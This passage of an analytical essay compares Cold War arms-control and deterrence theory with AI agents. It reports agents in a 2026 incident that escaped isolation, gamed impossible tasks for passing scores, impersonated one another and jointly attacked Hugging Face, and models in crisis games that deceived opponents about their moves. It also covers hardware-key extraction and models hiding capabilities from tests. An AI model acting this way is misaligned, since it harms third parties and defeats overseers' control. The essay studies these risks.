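### Can someone alter it afterwards?

If a battleship takes two years to build and spies have a 20 per cent chance of noticing it each month, the builder has less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing it in secret. But an owner can replace an AI agent's parameters in minutes, between one inspection and the next. Coe and Vaynman argued that the faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to monitor it. They also expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from their civilian counterparts. An inspection of an agent therefore shows only what the agent was like at that moment, unless it is then monitored continuously or protected from changes.

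*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* also considers putting the commitment outside the agent, in a mechanism simple enough for outsiders to understand. It compares this to Soviet nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. A rival would need to examine only the mechanism, not the agent's reasoning, but would learn nothing about what the agent might do by other means.

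### Does the machine run the inspected program?

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses how to check an AI agent's output without repeating the computation, and lists tampering with the computation and backdoors in the model among the threats. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular output came from the parameters with a particular hash, without revealing the parameters. Such proofs are slow to generate. In 2024, one system, zkLLM, took up to about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A proof also covers only the outputs for which the agent supplies one. It cannot show that an agent is peaceful unless someone can first define "peaceful" as a mathematical property of the program.

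Hardware attestation is much cheaper. A chip records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signed record can show that a genuine chip loaded the inspected program, and the chip can produce a new one every few minutes. The rival has to trust the manufacturer, which may be in the other side's country, and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip. The TEE.fail attack, described in 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between processor and memory and extract such keys from Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an agent's owner always has.

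These tools therefore help establish which program ran and whether it has changed, but they don't help predict what the program will do in a crisis. A developer examining its own model has the parameters and the machines, so it rarely doubts which program is running, but it still has to work out what the model would do when its inputs no longer suggest a test.

### Who could act as intermediary?

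States have had trouble finding an inspector that both sides trust. One side may fear that the inspector will hide evidence of cheating, while the other may fear that its rival will use inspections as cover for spying, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspections in Iraq. Two AI agents could build an intermediary together and check its design, so that neither could secretly bias it. The intermediary would report whether each agent meant to keep its commitments, but would have no power to punish.

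Such an arbitrator would probably need far more computing power than the agents it judged. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that no human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next movement, so a large advantage in intelligence may not be enough. The arbitrator's benefits would also have to justify the resources it used. Relying on existing trust would take fewer resources. If A and B understand each other because they share components, and B and C understand each other because they have a long history, B can vouch for A and C to each other, provided that B has no reason to lie.

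Clifton and colleagues warned that making commitments only somewhat more credible could encourage agents to make more threats, and so increase the total losses from conflict. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a result that the ability to simulate other agents can leave everyone worse off because it makes new threats possible. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

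### Agreements between states on AI

Proposals for AI treaties mostly avoid the question of intentions and go back to counting things. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a project to build superintelligence would need data centres so large that satellites would easily see them. States could then check on each other without inspections or revealing anything new.

The paper adds that the checks could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a race would be so dangerous. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a hunter needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will cooperate. If the stag were worth 11 instead of 3, confidence above 10 per cent would be enough. This argument works for governments that fear the race. A government that expects to win the race and control what it builds has a motive to cheat even if it is sure its rival will cooperate.

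Satellite images can also show a data centre, but not what its chips are doing. The same centre can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, much as an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore examines more than twenty mechanisms for checking compliance with rules about the models, data and code used in large-scale development and deployment. Sensors attached to chips could measure how much computing the chips do. Inspectors could repeat parts of a computation to see whether they get the reported result, and run tests to detect faked records. Checks confined to publicly available AI services would miss secret uses, such as a large cyber attack operation.

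Most of these methods bring back the trade-off, because the computation an inspector would repeat may contain the developer's most valuable secrets. The inspected state also has to trust the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that trusted agreements will probably require states to verify every technical layer the checks depend on. It suggests that rivals could develop the tools together in public and pay outsiders to find flaws, so that neither side could easily plant a weakness.

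Counting chips is a better way to monitor training than to monitor what happens afterward. Training a leading model takes many chips for a long time, but someone can copy the finished model's parameters without leaving any sign a satellite could see. A treaty could therefore limit which models states build more easily than how they use them.

| What a rival wants to know | Cold War state | Present language-model agent | Idealised transparent agent |
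|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is it? | Visible for silos and large ships, less so for mobile missiles | Partly, through tests on which it may underperform | Yes |
| What does it intend? | No | Partly, since examiners find some hidden aims, but it may recognise tests | Yes |
| Is the inspected thing the one that will act? | Yes, for a weapon | Partly, through hashes and signed records from chips | Yes |
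| Are there others in hiding? | Hard to hide large weapons, easier to hide small ones | No reliable way to tell | Only if the inspection covers every machine it could use |
| Will it stay as it was? | Usually for months or years | Not without continuous checks | Yes, if it can bind itself and its successors |
| Is it safe to be inspected? | Often not | Not if the rival obtains the parameters | Yes, if the intermediary reports only the agreed facts |

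## States as single actors and AI systems made of many instances

An inspector can check whether a model file is the one an agent claims to run, but a dispute with an AI system may involve thousands of copies of that file, each doing a different task. Cold War theorists usually treated a government as a single actor, so they rarely had to consider such an opponent.

Allison (1968) spelled out this unitary actor assumption in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Under it, a nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences, and it picks the option it ranks highest. Schelling relied on this assumption when he argued that a nuclear balance is stable if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. The argument works only if someone on each side foresees the retaliation and can call off the attack.

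Fearon also treated states as single actors when he gave each one a single figure for the cost of war. He noted that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject. He left out wars that benefit leaders who don't bear the costs, although he thought such wars were very important in practice.

The earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, with a bargaining range from 50 to 70, shows why such wars need a separate explanation. If A's leader bears none of the costs, a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 60 to him, and the range shrinks to between 60 and 70. If he also expects to gain 12 by staying in office as a wartime leader, war is worth 72 to him, which is more than B will concede. The two countries still lose a total of 20 by fighting, though neither has hidden anything or broken a promise.

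### Three explanations of one blockade

Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game that an observer follows on a screen. The observer at first assumes that one person is moving the pieces. After several games, he may suspect that separate organisations are moving their own pieces by routine, or that several players with different aims are bargaining over every move. Allison used each of these three ideas to explain why the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962 after it discovered Soviet missiles there.

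Under the rational actor model, the blockade was the best of six options, which ranged from doing nothing to invading. It showed firmness without an attack, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and meant that any clash would take place at sea near Florida, where the US Navy was far stronger.

The organisational model starts from what the armed forces already knew how to do. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a small air strike on the missile sites. The Air Force told him that it could guarantee at most 90 per cent success, but it had never studied a small strike in detail. It had classed the missiles as mobile and assumed that only heavy bombing would work. Civilian experts found a week later that moving the missiles took six days, but by then the blockade had begun. Kennedy also ordered the Navy to stop ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev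 more time to think. Allison inferred from the ships' positions that the Navy had kept to its original line, about 500 miles out, and that Kennedy had to let one or more Soviet ships through, though he admitted that this was somewhat speculative.

The third model treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests. Kennedy had been politically vulnerable over Cuba since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, and Republicans had made the island the main issue of the 1962 congressional elections. His administration responded by denying that there were offensive missiles in Cuba, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy repeated the denial on television on 14 October, the day a spy plane took the first pictures of them. Some advisers could argue that the missiles changed little because Soviet weapons could already reach the United States, but Kennedy could hardly do nothing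 after giving his word that there were none in Cuba.

The organisational model also casts doubt on what it means for a state to have private information, because part of a government can have information that the people who need it lack. An agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but his report reached CIA headquarters on 21 September, two days after the intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send such missiles.

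Critics have found the models less rigorous than their reputation suggests. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined their internal logic and concluded that all three needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that a 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis and left some of the original problems unfixed. The models are more useful as a list of questions to ask about an opponent than as theories for predicting what it will do.

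### Accidents in nuclear organisations

Allison thought that the chance of nuclear war depended more on how organisations worked, including who could physically launch a missile and what actions an alert would trigger, than on the exact balance of weapons. In 1914, Tsar Nicholas II could mobilise the whole Russian army or none of it, because his generals had no plan for partial mobilisation.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare two schools of thought about dangerous technology. Optimists held that an organisation could prevent almost all serious accidents through good design, training and backup systems. Pessimists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Sagan found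 that the history fitted the pessimists' view better than he had expected.

One of Sagan's cases comes from the missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly, and it rang the bell for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. A man drove from the command centre towards the runway, flashing his headlights, and stopped them. The figure on the fence was probably a bear. The danger came from a safeguard, not from anyone behaving irrationally. Sagan also found that organisations learned less from such episodes than they should have, partly because the people involved had reasons to play them down.

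### What kind of party is an AI system?

An AI party to a conflict could be a single instance with one long-running task, all the instances of one model, a group of specialised subagents (perhaps using several models) that a coordinating agent directs, or a company in which people and AI systems share the work. Only the single instance resembles a player in a game-theory payoff table, and it is probably the weakest of the four.

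There is a case for treating the instances of one model as a single actor. They share parameters and training, so they respond alike to the same input. They have no careers to advance or departments to defend against rivals, unless someone's instructions give them the equivalent. Each can also predict what the others will do by considering what it would do.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how much similarity this takes. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose an instance expects its copy to make the same choice as itself with probability r. Cooperating is worth −1 × r − 3 × (1 − r) and defecting is worth −2r, so cooperating is better if r is above three quarters. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. An agent that counts only the effects it causes would defect even against a perfect copy.

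The case against treating instances as a single actor is that they rarely receive the same input. They have different instructions, tools and tasks, and a long-running instance builds up records that the others lack. Owners also update some copies and not others. Officials have similar problems even when they share a profession and a country, and Allison's rule that "where you stand depends on where you sit" could apply to two copies of a model if one defends a network and the other looks for ways into it. Instances may also be unable to find out what the others are doing.

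In Chupilkin's games, instances of the same model played against one another, and sharing parameters was not enough to prevent attacks. Instances of GPT-5 usually attacked each other, while instances of Sonnet usually did not.

### The attack of July 2026

The largest test so far was unplanned. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these later took part in an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

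Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how this happened. The agents had separate tasks, and those that joined in had usually been given one that was impossible to complete as instructed, so they shared the problem of how to get a passing score anyway. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget, and the newcomer began assigning work to others.

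*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* records that one investigator had assumed the attackers were offshoots of a single agent or part of a multi-agent test. They were separate agents that had found one another. Goldstein imagined AI systems using polls and a common currency to act together, but these agents needed only a message board and a few days to do so.

The figures suggest a looser organization than the sprawling hierarchy described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents were the main coordinators of the attack. Agents invented signals such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's work, but they still duplicated effort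 and sometimes came into conflict.

Participation rose quickly once one agent's breakthrough made the attack seem promising, from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group, and because they tended to help their "peers".

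The agents were not fully united. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong pointed out one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent, whose discoveries had made the attack possible, vetoed a plan to deceive people.

Having a common problem and a means of communication seems to have mattered at least as much to this cooperation as coming from the same model. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one unreleased research model, but the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they worked with the others. Sol accounted for about a tenth of the transcripts from the board, so its instances may have been less willing to attack, though the counts are too rough to settle this. Thousands of other agents never appeared on the board. Training may also have contributed, because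 an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

The investigators could not separate these causes. They had six days and could not run the main model again to see how its instances behaved on solvable tasks. They relied on Sol to read most of the transcripts and warned that Sol might have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Who can make a promise?

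When an ambassador signs a treaty, other officials are supposed to obey it. But one instance's promise to stop an attack does not bind the other instances. In July, agents had trouble telling who had written a message because some impersonated others. They eventually devised a way to sign messages cryptographically, which proves who made a promise but does not commit other instances to it.

If 1,000 instances each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a ceasefire and act independently, the chance that at least one breaks it is 63 per cent. If they always act alike, the chance is only 0.1 per cent, but any violation would involve all of them. A rival would prefer an opponent whose copies act alike if it fears a stray incident, but might prefer one whose copies act independently if it fears annihilation.

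Two artificial agents negotiating with each other therefore need promises from whoever controls all the instances on each side. This will usually be the owner, who can change every copy's instructions or cut off its tools. If an AI system has escaped its owner, the people bargaining with it would have no such controller to make the promise. Between states, the same officials would make promises as before, but a government would also have to make sure that every agent working for it had received the new orders. Kennedy could not be sure of this even with his own navy.

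### Whom does punishment deter?

Threatening to stop one instance is a weak threat because most runs end soon anyway. In July, some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks for the group.

Punishing the whole model has a different weakness, which is that it can deter the first attackers but not later ones. OpenAI responded to the attack by deactivating and encrypting the research model and barring its own researchers from using it. This stopped every instance, including any that had refused to take part. Suppose that an instance would gain 2 by joining an attack and lose 10 if the model were shut down. If its choice decides whether the model survives, it stays out. If hundreds of others have already attacked, the model is lost whatever it does, so it gains 2 by joining. Even the first attackers are deterred only if they care about the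 model's survival, which also determines whether copies protect a shared reputation.

Punishing only the instances that took part would restore each instance's reason to refuse, but it requires identifying them. The investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of computing on the July records, but they still could not answer some questions.

States aim threats at leaders, who can be deterred as they were in the Cold War. But an AI agent acting on an earlier instruction may not learn of the threat, or may not take it into account, so a government could attack even though its leader was fully deterred.

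### Who starts a war by accident?

Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its government would have had to decide whether OpenAI or Washington had ordered the attack. An observer using the rational actor model would look for a goal behind the attack and find one. Allison's other models allow for an outcome that nobody in charge intended, and a government that knows this has a reason to ask, before it retaliates, whether the attack was intended.

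The weeks before the attack resemble Sagan's cases. Agents were leaving each other messages in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and moved to a fresh system. The move erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were communicating again.

When a state uses several instances of an AI model to catch mistakes, the instances may be a source of danger because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose a government asks three analysts whether a warning of attack is genuine, and each wrongly confirms a false alarm one time in a hundred. If their errors are independent, all three will confirm a false alarm one time in a million. Three copies of a model that receive the same data may make the same error, so the chance could stay close to one in a hundred. Giving each copy different evidence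 would help, but it would not correct a misreading that all of them had learned in training. To catch that, the government would need models that different developers had trained separately, or people with enough time to check the warning in person.

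## Misperception and bias in states and in language models

Officials can share habits of misreading, as copies of one model can. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information to theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel sure of the theory. He drew on an experiment in which psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards whose suit colours were reversed. People took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards.

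Jervis did not think this habit was irrational in itself. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and people should not abandon a theory that explains a great deal over a few observations that don't fit. In 1795, the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, assumed he had made a mistake and missed the chance to discover Neptune. But an astronomer who gave up his theory after every odd reading would make no progress. Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain each fitted Hitler's actions to what they already believed, and Churchill turned out to be right without having been more open-minded. Jervis still thought that leaders err more often by holding on to a view too long than by dropping it too readily.

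Robert Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, describes several mistakes that leaders commonly make. They tend to see rivals as more hostile than they are. They also see them as more unified, so a local commander's blunder looks like part of a plan. And they overrate their own influence. When a rival does what they wanted, they credit their own policy, and when it doesn't, they look for the cause inside the rival's government.

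Threats can also fail because leaders, as Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception*, find other governments hard to read but assume that their own intentions are clear. Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so both began raiding. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that an attack on Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States, but many expected a limited war and then a settlement. American leaders thought their determination was obvious and made little effort to demonstrate it.

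### Secrets, errors and bias

Governments can also disagree without any bias, because each has private information. Verified disclosure can resolve such disagreements, but it does little against bias, because a biased government may conclude that its rival staged the evidence.

Caution and bias can look alike after one event, but not after several. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that its rival is hostile, and the rival then withdraws some troops. A peaceful rival would do this 60 per cent of the time, and a hostile one would do it 30 per cent of the time to deceive. The government should lower its estimate to 67 per cent. After five independent gestures of this kind, the estimate should be 11 per cent, so a government that is still 80 per cent sure is not learning from the evidence.

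Some misperceptions are errors with no bias towards hostility or restraint. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model of two groups, each member has a fixed chance of misreading what the other side just did. These errors can start a conflict between peaceful groups, but they also end it. As long as messages stay private, peace returns only when somebody mistakes an attack for restraint. With a 10 per cent error rate, this takes ten encounters on average. If members only ever mistook restraint for an attack, the fighting in this model would never stop.

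### When the challenger is afraid

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who worked with Jervis on the psychology of deterrence in the 1980s, argued that many challengers are trying to escape a danger, such as losing power at home, rather than looking for an opportunity, as deterrence theory usually assumes. A leader who sees no safe alternative to a challenge has a strong motive to believe it will succeed, and plays down warnings that it won't. Stein studied Egypt, whose leaders attacked Israel in 1973 although they knew Israel was stronger. Lebow studied the Argentine junta of 1982, which convinced itself that Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands.

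With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a retaliation risk just above 9 per cent is enough to deter a country from attacking if its payoff from doing nothing is 0. If that payoff is −3, the threshold rises to 36 per cent. Lebow and Stein added that a leader facing such a loss will also tend to underestimate the risk. If the true risk is 50 per cent and he convinces himself that it is 20, he attacks. A harsher threat may then make an attack more likely, because his position seems more desperate.

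Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in 1989 that studies of crises select cases in which deterrence had already failed. A leader who is deterred by a threat never starts the crisis, so historians seldom notice the successes. Lebow and Stein's cases therefore show how deterrence can fail, but not how often it does.

### Payne's simulated crises

Two studies from 2024 shaped later research on how language models behave in such crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models govern invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few used nuclear weapons. The researchers found no predictable pattern. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed considerably when the scenario changed.

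In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer crises with newer models. Two models played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with tactical nuclear strikes starting at 450. Nuclear-level moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

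GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair and one of each model against itself. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
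| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average size of its forecasting error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average direction of that error | 6 too high | 43 too low | 55 too high |

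At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, but all-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose scenario included a warning of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than Claude's or Gemini's. Its average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell slightly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. On the last turn of one deadline game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Much of Claude's poor record under deadlines is therefore due to the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

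Payne had not told the models to deceive, though his rules allowed it. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. Between 200 and 500 points, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne read this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Part of the difference may come from his measure, which counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the announcement. Low on the ladder, an action could be five steps above the announcement and still match, while most nuclear steps are more than 50 points apart. But the measure does not explain why nearly all of Claude's mismatches at the higher levels were upward.

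GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint, which its opponents exploited. When a deadline approached, that reputation helped it surprise them. Payne also thought, as Lebow had argued, that credible threats could speed up a war, because two copies of Claude that rated each other as credible finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also rated each other highly played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

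The models' threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27 per cent) and after four of 28 uses of nuclear weapons. To know whether threats helped, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne acknowledged that 21 games were too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. He also could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from other features of the scenarios that had them, several of which involved higher stakes, such as the destruction of the regime. His text and tables are inconsistent in places. For example, he writes that 86 per cent of games ended in a knockout, but his table shows 19 of 21, or 90 per cent.

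The scoring is a more serious limitation. In each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. An all-out nuclear strike could therefore win the game, while conceding only lost ground faster. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which Payne found somewhat alarming, but under these rules a player who wanted to win had little reason to choose them.

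Two later studies tested GPT-5.2 under different rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and asked every question five times with the answers in random order. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise on the last move of a game in which the opponent had no nuclear weapons and launching was certain to win.

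| Test | What the model had to do | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a long crisis in which escalation gains territory | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the final move when a launch wins without retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The units differ, since one game contains many decisions, but the range is too wide for any single figure to describe how warlike the model is. Jensen and colleagues also found that models chose nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, in 8 to 22 per cent of escalation answers depending on the model. The recent work thus supports the 2024 finding that the scenario matters a great deal. It does not clearly show whether models are more aggressive than people, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare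 with the models' answers.

### Human biases in models

*Cognitive and affective constraints on the decisionmaker* (DeLeon, 1977) summarised Jervis as saying that leaders rarely recognise their own preconceptions. The models in Payne's games often wrote down their preconceptions but still acted on them. In one turn, Claude noted that its analytical approach "may create overconfidence" and also threatened its opponent's cities.

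Gemini overestimated how far its opponents would escalate, as Jervis's claim about hostility would predict, but GPT-5.2 underestimated it and Claude did neither. The models' averages are hard to compare because the escalation scale has uneven steps, with eleven between 0 and 100 points but only one between 350 and 450.

Some of the errors look like examples of Jervis's first hypothesis. Late in one deadline game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real strike, then forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 escalated to its final warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. It is reasonable to expect more restraint from a player who has usually shown it, but Gemini gave too little weight to how the deadline had changed its opponent's incentives.

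The evidence for mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks the same way you do, is thinner. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, and Payne thought GPT-5.2 could not imagine that Claude was doing this on purpose. That is his interpretation of a few passages. A better test would compare how accurately each model forecasts a copy of itself and other models, since mirror-imaging should help with the copy and mislead with the others.

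Loss aversion is also difficult to identify in these games. People often take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and Payne reported in a 2025 paper that language models show the same tendency. GPT-5.2's late nuclear strikes seem to fit this pattern, but a player without the bias would also gamble when about to lose everything in a winner-takes-all game, because gambling could not make its outcome worse.

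Jensen and colleagues came closer to isolating a framing effect. They added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no significant rise for the other five models. Since the added text mentioned a nuclear strike, it may have partly suggested the nuclear answers. The country being advised had a larger effect. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect sound judgement, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

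Anchoring, strictly, means that an irrelevant starting figure pulls an estimate towards it. Payne hid the scores on his escalation ladder partly to prevent this, but the models still relied heavily on the wording of their instructions. His scenarios told a declining power that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges around the world, and Claude justified escalating by citing the "cascade effects" of giving way. The scenarios also told one leader that he was unpredictable and had an intuitive style "with bravado", and Gemini, in that role, described its own style in the same words. Payne replied that each model kept its character whichever side it played. That is reasonable evidence that the models differ, but the reasons they gave may still have come from the instructions.

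### Errors without a human counterpart

Researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly with no memory carried over between answers, which is impossible with a minister. Jensen and colleagues asked models each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation questions. On 24 per cent of those questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues had found similar instability in simulations of military crises, where rerunning the same prompt changed the decision.

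Inconsistent answers matter when a government uses a model as an adviser. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time. An official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. If he already favours a threat, he can keep the answer that agrees with him, so the model's inconsistency reinforces the habit that Jervis described. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

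The language a model reasons in can matter even more. In one of Touchent's scenarios, where the state was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the figure for the English prompt to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. People may also judge differently in another language, but few would change a decision this much because they were told which language to think in.

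A model's training data can also include the theories that researchers are using the model to test. Payne took the models' talk of credibility and escalation as support for Schelling and Kahn. But he based the game's escalation ladder on Kahn's, and the training data probably included both authors. Every game about a shift in power contained reasoning about a closing window of opportunity, which Payne counted as evidence for a theory of rising and declining powers. Claude, however, attributed its reasoning to the scenario, which it said "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Human strategists also read Schelling, but they can check his theories against other experience.

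### Human writing or an artificial test?

These results may mean that language models misperceive as people do because they learned from human writing. Touchent's experiment is the best evidence that the writing matters, because the rules and payoffs were the same in every language. When the models reasoned in Japanese, they brought up moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggested that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not inspect the training data. French prompts stopped Claude Sonnet from launching when it was already winning, but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate from 53 to 100 per cent. If human writing is the source of these effects, it made some models more restrained, which is not the misperception that Jervis described.

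The errors may instead come from the test. GPT-5.2's results differed greatly under three sets of rules, and models repeated phrases from their instructions, both of which support this reading. Jensen and colleagues found that models that rejected all the listed answers often proposed combining or qualifying them. On arms control, all 14 responses that rejected the listed answers proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the list.

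Neither reading explains why the models differ so much, even though they presumably learned from overlapping text and took the same test within each study. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers. The developers' later training probably accounts for some of the difference. Payne suspected that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human ratings, which tend to favour harmless answers, but he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. On the present evidence, the rules of a test seem to be a better explanation than human bias for how often models escalate, while human writing explains more of the reasons they give.

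Several experiments could distinguish between the two readings. People could play Payne's game under the same rules. If they too refused every concession and struck just before the deadline, the rules would be the likely cause, whereas if only the models did so, the cause would lie in the models. A model would reproduce human misperception only if it also erred in the same direction as people on the same questions. Researchers could change the scoring so that using nuclear weapons lowers a player's score and making a concession can raise it. They could also keep the payoffs and remove every word about weapons and states, which should change the models' choices if those words cause the bias. At greater expense, they could train two small models on the same text, with writing on strategy removed for one of them.

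It would also help to know whether a model interprets the crisis as a game. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

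## Objections to Cold War game theory and to its reuse

In Payne's simulated crises, the outcome depended heavily on how he had scored each move. Critics of the Cold War strategists similarly argued in the 1960s that an analyst's choice of numbers largely determined the conclusion.

### Invented numbers

In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), Philip Green began by criticizing Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*, which drew on a 1958 RAND study of civil defence. Green objected that nobody could have studied civil defence in a nuclear war, because no such war had taken place. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a likely attack ranged from 2 to 90 million. He was confident that the United States could cope with any one of radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties, but he admitted that his group had not studied their combined effects.

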